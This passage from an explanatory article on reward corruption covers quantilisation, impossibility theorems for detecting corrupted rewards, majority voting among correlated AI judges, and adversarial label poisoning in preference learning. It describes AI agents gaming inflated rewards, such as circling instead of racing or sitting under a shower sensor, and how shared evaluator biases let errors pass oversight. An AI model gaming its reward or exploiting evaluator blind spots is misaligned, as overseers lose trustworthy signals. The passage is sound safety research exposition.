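3. It picks one state from the list, each with equal probability.
4. It goes to that state and stays there.

Suppose the robot finds ten places with a reward reading of at least 0.8, and only the shower's reading is false. A robot that maximises observed reward goes to the shower if that reading is the highest. The quantilising robot picks one of the ten places at random, so it goes to the shower one time in ten and otherwise earns at least 0.8 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.72.

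### The regret bound

Everitt and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret under three assumptions. First, at most q of the |S| states are corrupt. Second, the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is. Third, for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ. For example, at least half of the states must have a reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a fifth must have a reward of 0.8 or more.

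Let m be the number of states on the agent's list. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are on the list with a true reward of 0, and every other state on it is worth exactly δ. The expected true reward per step is then

δ × (1 − q / m)

Because good states are plentiful, m is at least (1 − δ) × |S|. The expected true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ) × |S|))

A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states on the list but also shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. With 25 states, one of them corrupt, the guaranteed reward is 0.46 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.9. At 0.96, the list may contain only the corrupt state, and the guarantee falls to zero. The best threshold is

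δ = 1 − √(q / |S|)

An agent that knew the environment could earn at most 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q / |S|))²

If one state in 25 is corrupt, the square root of that fraction is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 and the bound is 0.36. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold rises to about 0.97 and the bound falls to about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the RL and CR agents can both have a regret close to 1. The quantilising agent does not require information about which states are corrupt, but its designer needs a limit on how many there are, and the bound weakens quickly as that limit rises, reaching 0.64 for four corrupt states in 25.

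### Why choosing at random helps

Everitt and colleagues compare the agent with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first ensures that no particular input is reliably slow. Similarly, if an agent always picks the same one of five promising states, then in the worst possible environment that state is the corrupt one. An agent that picks at random gets the corrupt state only one time in five, whichever state that is.

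If chance alone decided which of the five was corrupt, the fixed choice would also be wrong one time in five, and randomising would gain nothing. But corruption often makes a state look better than it is, so corrupt states tend to be the ones an agent prefers, as with the shower and the boat-racing lagoon. A sensor that fails in a random place but always reads 1 when it fails will lead a maximiser to the corrupt state just as reliably as an adversary would.

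Other common ways of adding randomness do not give the same protection. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action a fraction ε of the time (ε is not a flip rate here) and otherwise takes the action that looks best. A softmax agent takes every action with some probability, which grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Both kinds of agent choose the uncorrupted state at most 1% of the time, however much randomness the designer adds. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 has both states on its list and picks each half of the time, for an average true reward of 0.45.

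### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table shows the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
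|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile and spent nearly all its time there. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.924, compared with 0.915 for the quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8. Q-learning looked slightly better on observed reward alone, but its true reward was about 80 times lower than the quantilising agent's.

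The number of goal tiles matters because the guarantee assumes good states are plentiful. With four goal tiles and the corrupt tile, five tiles have an observed reward of at least 0.8, exactly as many as the derivation requires on a grid of 25. A random pick from these five should earn 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, close to the measured values. The expected reward falls to 0.60 with two goal tiles and to 0.45 with one, where half of the picks land on the corrupt tile.

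The scarcity of good tiles does not fully explain the results with one goal tile. Empty tiles have a reward of only 0.1, so all three thresholds put the same two tiles on the list and should give the same result. Instead, true reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rose, too large a difference to be chance over 100 runs. The simulated agent must have differed from the one in the proof, but Everitt and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

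Results also varied a lot between runs. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.32, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. The guarantee covers the average over many picks, so a designer with only one robot may still end up with one that picks the corrupt tile.

### What the agent gives up

An agent that settles for a good option will sometimes pass over a better one whose reward was real. In the boat-racing game, going in circles scored about 20% more than winning the race. Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilising agent would have to accept about 20% less observed reward for its options to include many winning strategies. When corruption inflates the reward far more, as it can when an agent rigs its own sensor, the threshold has to be much lower to include ordinary behaviour, and the agent may then pick something mediocre.

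The simple agent also works only if it can stay in one state and keep collecting reward, which real tasks seldom allow. A cleaning robot runs out of dirt and has to move on, so it must choose between policies instead of states. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward does not work if many of them depend on the same corrupt state. If that state is the shower, and the house has a thousand routes to it but only one good cleaning routine, nearly every high-scoring policy ends in the shower.

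Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general agent that links each policy to the states that supply its reward, with no state linked to more than one policy. The agent picks one of these states at random and follows the policy linked to it. The shower then counts only once, however many routes lead there. A policy that earns its reward in many states is also more likely to be chosen, which is sensible because those states are unlikely to all be corrupt.

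The general agent is a theoretical device. It has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves per tile has about 3 × 10¹⁷ such policies. Its guarantee can also be weak, because travelling between rewarding states lowers the average reward. If a robot walks a loop of four rooms, two with a reward of 1 and two with none, its average reward is 0.5. The threshold for this policy can therefore be no higher than 0.5, even if both readings of 1 are accurate.

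A designer can instead limit the agent's capabilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study highly capable agents that pursue a fixed but imperfect measure of outcomes. Under their conditions, maximising the measure leads to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. They prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid would be unlikely to do serious harm if it acted at random, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

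### Staying close to what people do

Taylor's original agent weights its options by a base distribution, such as how often a person would take each action, instead of treating them as equally likely. It then picks at random from the top part of that distribution, for example the top 10%, ranked by its own estimate of value. This makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, the agent will do it at most once in 1,000, even if its corrupted reward ranks the disaster first, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to once in 100.

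MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, also describes the method's weaknesses. The result depends heavily on the base distribution, and the agent does badly in repeated games. If a harm requires the same rare choice twice in a row, an agent that picks from the top 10% each time can be 100 times as likely as a person to cause it. If the harm requires six such choices in a row, the agent can be a million times as likely to cause it.

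The best strategy also depends on the direction of the corruption. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well, on average, on whatever the reward leaves out. If the observed reward can be far too high but only slightly too low, quantilising gives the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy. If it can be far too low but only slightly too high, either copying people or maximising the reward gives a better guarantee. If it can be far off in both directions, only copying people gives any guarantee. The shower's inflated reading is an example of the first case.

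Carey tested the method on three games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, the agent was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but its reward measured how far the robot leaned. An agent that maximised this reward leaned forward and fell over. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of human attempts did much better, and clearly beat an agent that copied all of them. Quantilisers also beat the maximiser in a driving game and in pinball, but did somewhat worse than plain copying in both. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. Even there, the guarantee describes an ideal quantiliser, while Carey's agents had to learn from a limited number of recordings, with only 38 games in the top tenth of the 380 recorded.

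### Close equivalents in language models

The closest common technique for language models is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Any given response has N chances to appear, so it is at most N times as likely to be returned as it was under the original model. Picking from the top 1/N of responses has the same limit, so choosing a small N is a form of optimising less.

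*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward model is imperfect, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical value. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. The paper's alternative method accepts or rejects sampled responses at random, in a way that limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. The accuracy of this method did not fall as N grew.

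Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested soft best-of-n, which chooses among sampled responses by softmax instead of always taking the top-scoring one. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the scores so that, among the highest-scoring responses, a higher score meant a worse response. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong, well-tuned softmax selection earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response, with about 50 or more samples. They also trained reward models on preference data with 25% label noise. In runs where true reward eventually fell as the number of samples grew, softmax selection kept it at its peak.

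Softmax works here because the language model supplies the candidates, and few of its ordinary responses have badly inflated scores. It failed in the earlier example because 99 of the 100 actions led to the corrupt state. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm also needs a sample of true rewards to find the right amount of randomness, and a quantilising agent has no such sample.

A similar test on robots found smaller gains. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It proposed 75 candidate movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the robot safely completed 43.8% of tasks without selection, 48.7% when it took the top-scoring movement, and 53.0% with a softmax choice. Too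 much randomness lost most of the benefit, and the best amount depended on the type of error.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still chooses the response with the top score, but first lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the model. This targets the same weakness, since reward models are least reliable on responses unlike those they usually see.

All of these methods select from the outputs of an ordinary model and do not train the model to quantilise. Forethought, a research organisation, says in a reply to a reader of its newsletter that how to train a model to do this is an open problem.

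## Can the data reveal which observations are corrupted?

A quantilising agent accepts a lower reward because it can't tell which readings are false. An agent that could tell would ignore them and choose the state with the highest remaining reading. Whether an agent can do this depends on how the observations relate to each other. It can compare sources if several report on the same state and fail independently, but if only one source ever reports a state's reward, more data from that source won't expose an error.

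### Why unrestricted corruption is undetectable

Everitt and colleagues first consider what happens when the true reward and the corruption function could be anything at all. Their proof pairs every CRMDP with a mirror image:

mirror true reward(s) = 1 − R(s)

mirror corruption_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Here R(s) is the original true reward and C_s is the original corruption function. The observed reward in the mirror image is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C_s(R(s)), the observed reward in the original. An agent therefore sees the same data in both and behaves the same way.

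Suppose the house robot reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| | Reading | True reward, original | True reward, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original, the shower reading is false. In the mirror image, the shower reading is accurate and the kitchen reading is false.

Now let the robot act for t steps. Write G for the true reward it collects in the original, and M and m for the most and the least that any policy could collect there. At every step, the two true rewards add up to 1, so the robot collects t − G in the mirror image, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regret is

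- M − G in the original
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the robot does, so at least one is at least half of M − m. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original environment. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest proves the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum regret.

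Over 100 steps in the example, M is 80 and m is 0. A robot that always stays in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the original and 80 in the mirror image, and one that always stays in the shower has the reverse. A robot that divides its time equally between the two rooms has a regret of 40 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Why limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough

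An agent can perform badly even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues study a much easier class of environments, in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. They prove that the CR agent, which infers the true reward and maximises it, can still have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. This is the worst possible regret, because true rewards in the proof range from 1/n to 1.

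Take six states whose readings rise in equal steps from 1/6 to 1.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward in the bad case | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The CR agent visits every state, updates its beliefs and settles in the state with the highest expected true reward, say state 6. In the bad case, only states 1 and 6 are corrupt, and the agent earns 1/6 per step while an informed agent would earn 1 in state 1, so its regret is 5/6. It never discovers the mistake because it observes a reward of 1 on every visit to state 6 and 1/6 on every visit to state 1.

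A more suspicious agent has the same problem. If it distrusts perfect readings and prefers state 5, it does badly when state 5 is worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1. The theorem covers any beliefs that leave the agent with a single favourite state after exploring, as nearly all beliefs do. Adding states whose readings are certain to be accurate doesn't help, because those readings carry no information about the original six.

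The worst case gets worse as corruption becomes rarer. With two corrupt states in 100, the CR agent's regret can reach 0.99, while a quantilising agent's regret is at most 0.26.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". The agent doesn't know exactly how the evidence relates to the true reward, and if its designers knew, they could undo the corruption themselves. Their theorem is the strongest formal result against treating the reward as evidence, but it concerns the worst case. If the readings are accurate in 99% of the environments a robot might face and the bad case accounts for the other 1%, an agent that trusts state 6 loses less than 0.01 per step on average. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the agent believes, but it does not show that an agent with well-founded beliefs will usually fail.

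### How cross-checking reveals the true reward

In the six-state example, the agent learned each state's reward only while it was in that state, so nothing could contradict a false reading. With decoupled feedback, the agent instead receives a reading about a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. Some states may be impossible to observe from others. The impossibility theorem still applies if any number of states can produce corrupt readings, because their false readings could all agree. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is limited here too.

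The model assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. If the robot's receiver works in the hallway, everything it learns in the hallway is accurate, including what it learns about the shower. At most q places are corrupt. Under these conditions, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from either

- a place that its designers have made safe from corruption, or
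- more than 2q places.

In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If one place may be corrupt, the agent needs three places, because at least two will be sound and agree, forming a majority. With only two places, the agent couldn't tell which was right if they disagreed.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt.

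| | Learned in state 1 | Learned in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled agent | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. The decoupled agent can rule out everything except (0, 1), because any other pair would make both sets of readings wrong. Two sets of readings were enough here because they happened to agree.

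When the condition holds, the CR agent's average regret goes to zero. A simpler agent could explore until it knows the true reward and then apply a standard learning algorithm, and its average regret would go to zero in every environment under consideration. The CR agent minimizes expected regret under its beliefs, so its expected regret can't be higher than the simpler agent's. But its expected regret would eventually be higher if it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some environment it considered possible. Better data therefore lets the agent that did as badly as possible with six states succeed without changing how it reasons.

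The theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't guarantee that it is quick. For a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves, the proof's upper bound on the expected learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The proof assumes that the agent moves at random, so an agent that explores more purposefully should need far fewer.

### Which kinds of feedback allow it

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four ways of learning values:

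- In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. It meets the condition only if there is no corruption at all.
- An agent that watches a human act, as in CIRL, learns mainly about states that the human could soon reach. Each state therefore has few observation points, often too few for a reliable vote.
- An agent could learn human values from stories, such as news reports, novels and fairy tales. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, so each state can have many observation points. If one corrupt place supplies only stories about how wonderful the agent is, the others will outvote it.
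- A supervisor can occasionally make a careful evaluation of a situation. The agent can receive these evaluations in a laboratory where its designers have checked the equipment, which provides a safe place.

Stories and supervisor checks can therefore solve the problem of faulty sensors under fairly realistic assumptions, while ordinary reinforcement learning and watching a human probably can't. Everitt and colleagues suggest that combining sources is safest. People also combine sources, learning from pleasure and pain, other people's behavior, stories and their parents. Similarly, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

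The condition also explains why the CIRL robot failed when it misread a person in the second of two rooms. In the first room, the robot's action alone decided the next move, so the person's behaviour there carried no information about which room they liked. The person could influence the next move only from the second room, so all the evidence came from the one place where the camera might be faulty. If the person could also influence the moves out of the first room, and the robot knew its camera worked there, their choices would show which room they preferred.

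### Detecting corruption from the shape of the reward

An agent without a second observation point may still be able to compare a state with its neighbours. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually and that corruption shows up as sudden spikes. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states may differ by no more than that distance. If two observed rewards differ by more, the pair counts as a violation. The paper also assumes that corrupt states are involved in more or larger violations than sound ones.

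The algorithm ranks the states by their violations and starts with the worst. It marks a state as corrupt if its reading conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state with no such conflict.

Suppose five rooms in a row have readings of 6, 7, 11, 9 and 10, and the distance between two rooms is the number of steps between them. The third room's reading conflicts with three others. For example, it is 4 higher than the second room's, where the limit is 1. No other room has more than one conflict, so the algorithm marks the third room first. The remaining readings are consistent, so the algorithm stops. The agent can also recover the third room's reward, which must be 8, because the second room's reading of 7 allows at most 8 and the fourth room's reading of 9 requires at least 8.

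This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the assumptions rule out the mirror image of this example. They require at least one sound state, but in the mirror image all five readings would be false.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two grids of 25 cells. A standard learning algorithm trained on the corrupted reward went to a corrupt cell and earned a true reward of 48. With the detection method, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward. It needed 1.8 times as many episodes as that agent on one grid and 2.1 times as many on the other.

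The algorithm's weakness is that the designer has to provide the distance, which must suit the true reward. A true reward can also change abruptly. For example, the edge of a cliff is much worse than the path beside it, and the algorithm would treat an accurate reading there as corrupted unless the distance allowed for the change. Corruption that spreads smoothly across neighbouring states can escape detection.

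### When the observers make the same mistakes

The majority vote works for sensors because a faulty sensor in one place has no effect on the others. But Everitt and colleagues say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. A rater who prefers long answers, for example, will prefer them wherever the robot is. A second rater helps only if they make different mistakes.

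Suppose each of five raters gets 20% of comparisons wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of comparisons, and adding raters reduces this towards zero. If they all misjudge the same 20% of comparisons, the majority is wrong on 20%, however many raters vote. In the theorem's terms, a shared bias corrupts every observer, so the number of observers can never exceed 2q.

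The best measurements of shared errors come from AI judges, which developers now often use in place of human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

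effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge did as well as the majority. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, on which RE-PO builds, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy. These closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

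Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared groups of judges on 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 smaller open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
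| The 5 smaller models and 6 leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more errors. Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent evidence but not the most accurate majority vote, because the weaker models were often wrong.

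A majority vote can miss correct answers that are present in the data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Mistakes overlap less when the observers are of different kinds. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to judge whether images were synthetic. The correlation between two models' correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84, but between people and any one model it was only 0.26 to 0.34. This supports the advice to combine sources, provided that they really differ.

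People's errors overlap too, though the evidence is thinner. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had been random, the average should have barely changed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent and well-organised answers led evaluators to fill in gaps and resolve contradictions themselves, so evaluators who read the same persuasive answer can all make the same mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that new biases may become relevant as AI improves and answers become harder to rate.

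### Why agreement is a poor guide

A developer cannot always detect shared errors by checking how closely the judges agree. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers for up to 20% of pairs so that judges who tended to favour an answer because of its position were wrong together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, but accuracy fell to 79% on the pairs where at least three quarters of them agreed.

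They built this case deliberately, so it does not show how common such failures are. But similar groups exist in unaltered data. In one dataset, removing a single cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 pairs the majority had got wrong.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between judges can expose individual judges' mistakes, but not a mistake that all of them endorse. The paper also cites a method that recovers the quality of answers without trusted labels by modelling the shared causes of judges' errors. The method's guarantee holds only if that model has the right structure, so it again depends on an assumption about the corruption.

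### When the model of the person is wrong

An agent that can't average out a shared bias could try to model it. No model of a person will be exactly right, so the usefulness of this approach depends on how much a small error in the model distorts what the agent infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

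The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's predictions, but whose true reward is very far from the one the agent infers. In the proof, this person's behaviour differs from the predictions only at the exact actions in the data, which the person is most likely to choose. Very similar actions remain unlikely, so the demonstrations may not represent how the person usually behaves. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

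The encouraging result excludes these abrupt changes. It assumes that people respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, and c measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. In tests with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small modelling errors did not lead to large reward errors.

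This result supports treating corrupted observations as evidence, but it assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the model of the person were correct. It therefore doesn't cover cases like the mirror image, where two explanations fit the data equally well.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) shows how such a case can arise with people. A diner might choose repeatedly between two restaurants and remember half of all bad meals as good. If 80% of the first restaurant's meals are good and 40% of the second's, the diner will remember 90% and 70% as good. An unbiased diner in another town, where the figures really are 90% and 70%, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which diner is biased, however long they watch.

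The damage in this example is limited because the biased diner still ranks the restaurants correctly. The observer would estimate the difference between them as 20 percentage points instead of 40. The ranking reverses only if bad meals are more likely than good ones to leave a good impression, which resembles the sign ambiguity among annotators.

Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, but a strongly biased one keeps choosing it, because people with this bias discount bad outcomes more when they already expect good ones. This intervention can miss a fixed bias, since somebody who notices every failure but overlooks some successes would react to the failures just as an unbiased person would. It also requires an assistant to spoil its user's choices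 on purpose, which few users would welcome.

Modelling evaluators' beliefs can help when what they saw misled them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a person who wrongly believes that a robot has grasped a ball. Their approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped, but poor evidence that they like what the robot did. A learner that models the belief can infer the first without the second, although some ambiguity may remain. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that ambiguity can remain even when the learner knows exactly what the evaluators could see. If two outcomes always look the same on camera, feedback from people watching that camera cannot show which one they prefer.

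### What would settle the question in practice

A developer who suspects corruption needs at least one observation that would not share the suspected fault. For a sensor, this could be a reading from a second device or from a place where the first device has passed a test. When such readings are hard to get, the method of Mancuso and colleagues can help choose them. It puts upper and lower limits on the reward of each suspect state, so the developer can check the states where knowing the true reward would narrow the possible regret most.

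For human or AI raters, the equivalent is a set of cases whose answers the developer has established in some other way. Hossain and colleagues' methods for adjusting to shared errors need about 100 trusted labels, which is enough to detect a large problem. If a panel like Kohli's should be right 94% of the time but is right only 72% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 cases will usually be within 5 percentage points of 72%, so the shortfall is easy to detect.

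Trusted cases can also help find individual bad labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used small sets of examples in which the better answer was concise or avoided flattery. It estimated how each training label affected a reward model's performance on those examples, and flagged the labels in the helpful-harmless data that hurt performance most. Four people then relabelled the flagged pairs without seeing the original labels. The results suggested that biases towards length and flattery were not uncommon in the data, though two of the four people had co-written the paper.

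When the feedback is behaviour, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends watching people do tasks whose rewards the developer already knows. The learner can then find out how people's behaviour relates to what they want, instead of assuming it.

The trusted cases have to include the kind that evaluators get wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, a fully capable system will learn to reproduce them. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Those two policies differ only on code that would fool the engineer, so testing the system on code the engineer judges correctly can't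 distinguish them.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a shared bias affects 1% of comparisons, a random sample of 100 trusted cases will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A developer who suspects a particular bias can test for it more effectively by choosing cases where it would change the preference, such as a short correct answer next to a long wrong one.

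## Does it matter whether the corruption is accidental or adversarial?

Suppose five people each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, the majority decides each question, and about 10 of the 100 labels then get reversed. If each label flips at random with probability 0.1, a question comes out wrong only when at least three of its five labels flip. The probability of that is 0.86%, so on average 0.17 of the 20 questions come out wrong. An adversary with 10 flips can overturn any three questions it chooses by flipping three labels on each.

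Accidents can produce the same pattern. If a confusing instruction makes three raters misread the same three questions, their nine errors do as much damage as the adversary. The result of a majority vote depends on where the errors fall, whether or not anybody intended them. Intention matters when the developer responds by changing the method, because an adversary can study the new method and move the flips, while a confusing instruction stays the same.

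### Four limits on corruption

No method can guarantee anything against unlimited corruption, so each guarantee starts from a limit. The literature uses four main ones:

- **Random flips.** Each label flips independently with probability ε.
- **A chosen fraction.** An adversary inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a share α of it in any way.
- **A fixed number of flips.** An adversary reverses at most K labels of its choice.
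- **A budget over time.** The agent collects labels while it acts, and the total corruption over the whole run has a limit.

The first three limits differ in what happens as the dataset grows. The table shows how many of the 20 questions come out wrong as more people answer each one.

| Labels per question | Random flips at rate 0.1 (average) | Adversary with 10% of all labels | Adversary with 10 flips |
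|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.0007 | 3 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.000003 | 3 | 0 |

Collecting more labels corrects for random flips and for a fixed number of adversarial flips, but not for adversarial flips whose number grows with the dataset. The error that remains in the estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, though. If there is only one question and everybody answers it correctly, an adversary who flips 10% of the labels lowers support for the right answer from 100% to 90%, and the majority is still right.

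### Why a chosen fraction leaves a lasting error

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves the corresponding result for preference learning. It covers models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, trained through a reward model or with DPO.

Training follows the average effect of all n labels, so each label contributes 1/n of it. Random errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so their contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An adversary who controls a fraction α of the labels can make them all point the same way, which keeps their contribution at α as n grows. With α = 0.05, the adversary's contribution is 0.05 whether there are 100 labels or a million, while the contribution of random errors falls from about 0.1 to 0.001.

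If the comparisons cover all the features well, the error is at most of the order of

α + c / √n, where c = 1 / (1 − 2ε)

This leaves out factors for coverage quality and reward size. The factor c comes from correcting for random flips at rate ε, as in robust DPO. If coverage is poor, √α replaces α in the bound, so corrupting 1% of the labels could cause an error on the order of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

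Poor coverage helps an adversary because altering a few labels can corrupt all the data on a rarely covered topic. Suppose that only 50 of 10,000 comparisons concern tax advice. An adversary who can alter 1% of the labels can flip 100, enough to reverse every comparison about tax advice with 50 left over.

These are upper limits, so the real damage may be smaller. But Zhou and colleagues argue that a known lower limit for learning from numerical rewards, proportional to α, also applies to learning from preferences. If so, no method can remove the error completely. It is still an open question whether the error has to be as large as √α under poor coverage.

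For random flips alone, the paper proves that the error of robust DPO shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. According to the paper, Chowdhury and colleagues' own proof gives only the fourth root in the general case. Halving the error takes four times as many labels at the square-root rate, compared with 16 times as many at the fourth-root rate.

### Corruption before and after privacy noise

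A preference label can reveal something personal, such as how much financial risk a person accepts. To protect raters, software can flip each label with a known probability before anyone else sees it, a method statisticians call randomised response. A single label then reveals little about its rater, but the learner can still correct for the flips on average.

Suppose 1,000 raters split evenly between A and B, and the software flips each label with probability 0.3. If a share q of the labels it sends favour A, the learner estimates the true share as (q − 0.3) / 0.4. An adversary changes 50 labels from B to A.

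- If the adversary acts before the software, 55% of the labels favour A when they reach it and 52% when they leave it. The learner estimates (0.52 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 55%, which is 5 points too high.
- If the adversary acts after the software, 50% of the labels favour A when they leave it and 55% when they reach the learner. The learner estimates (0.55 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

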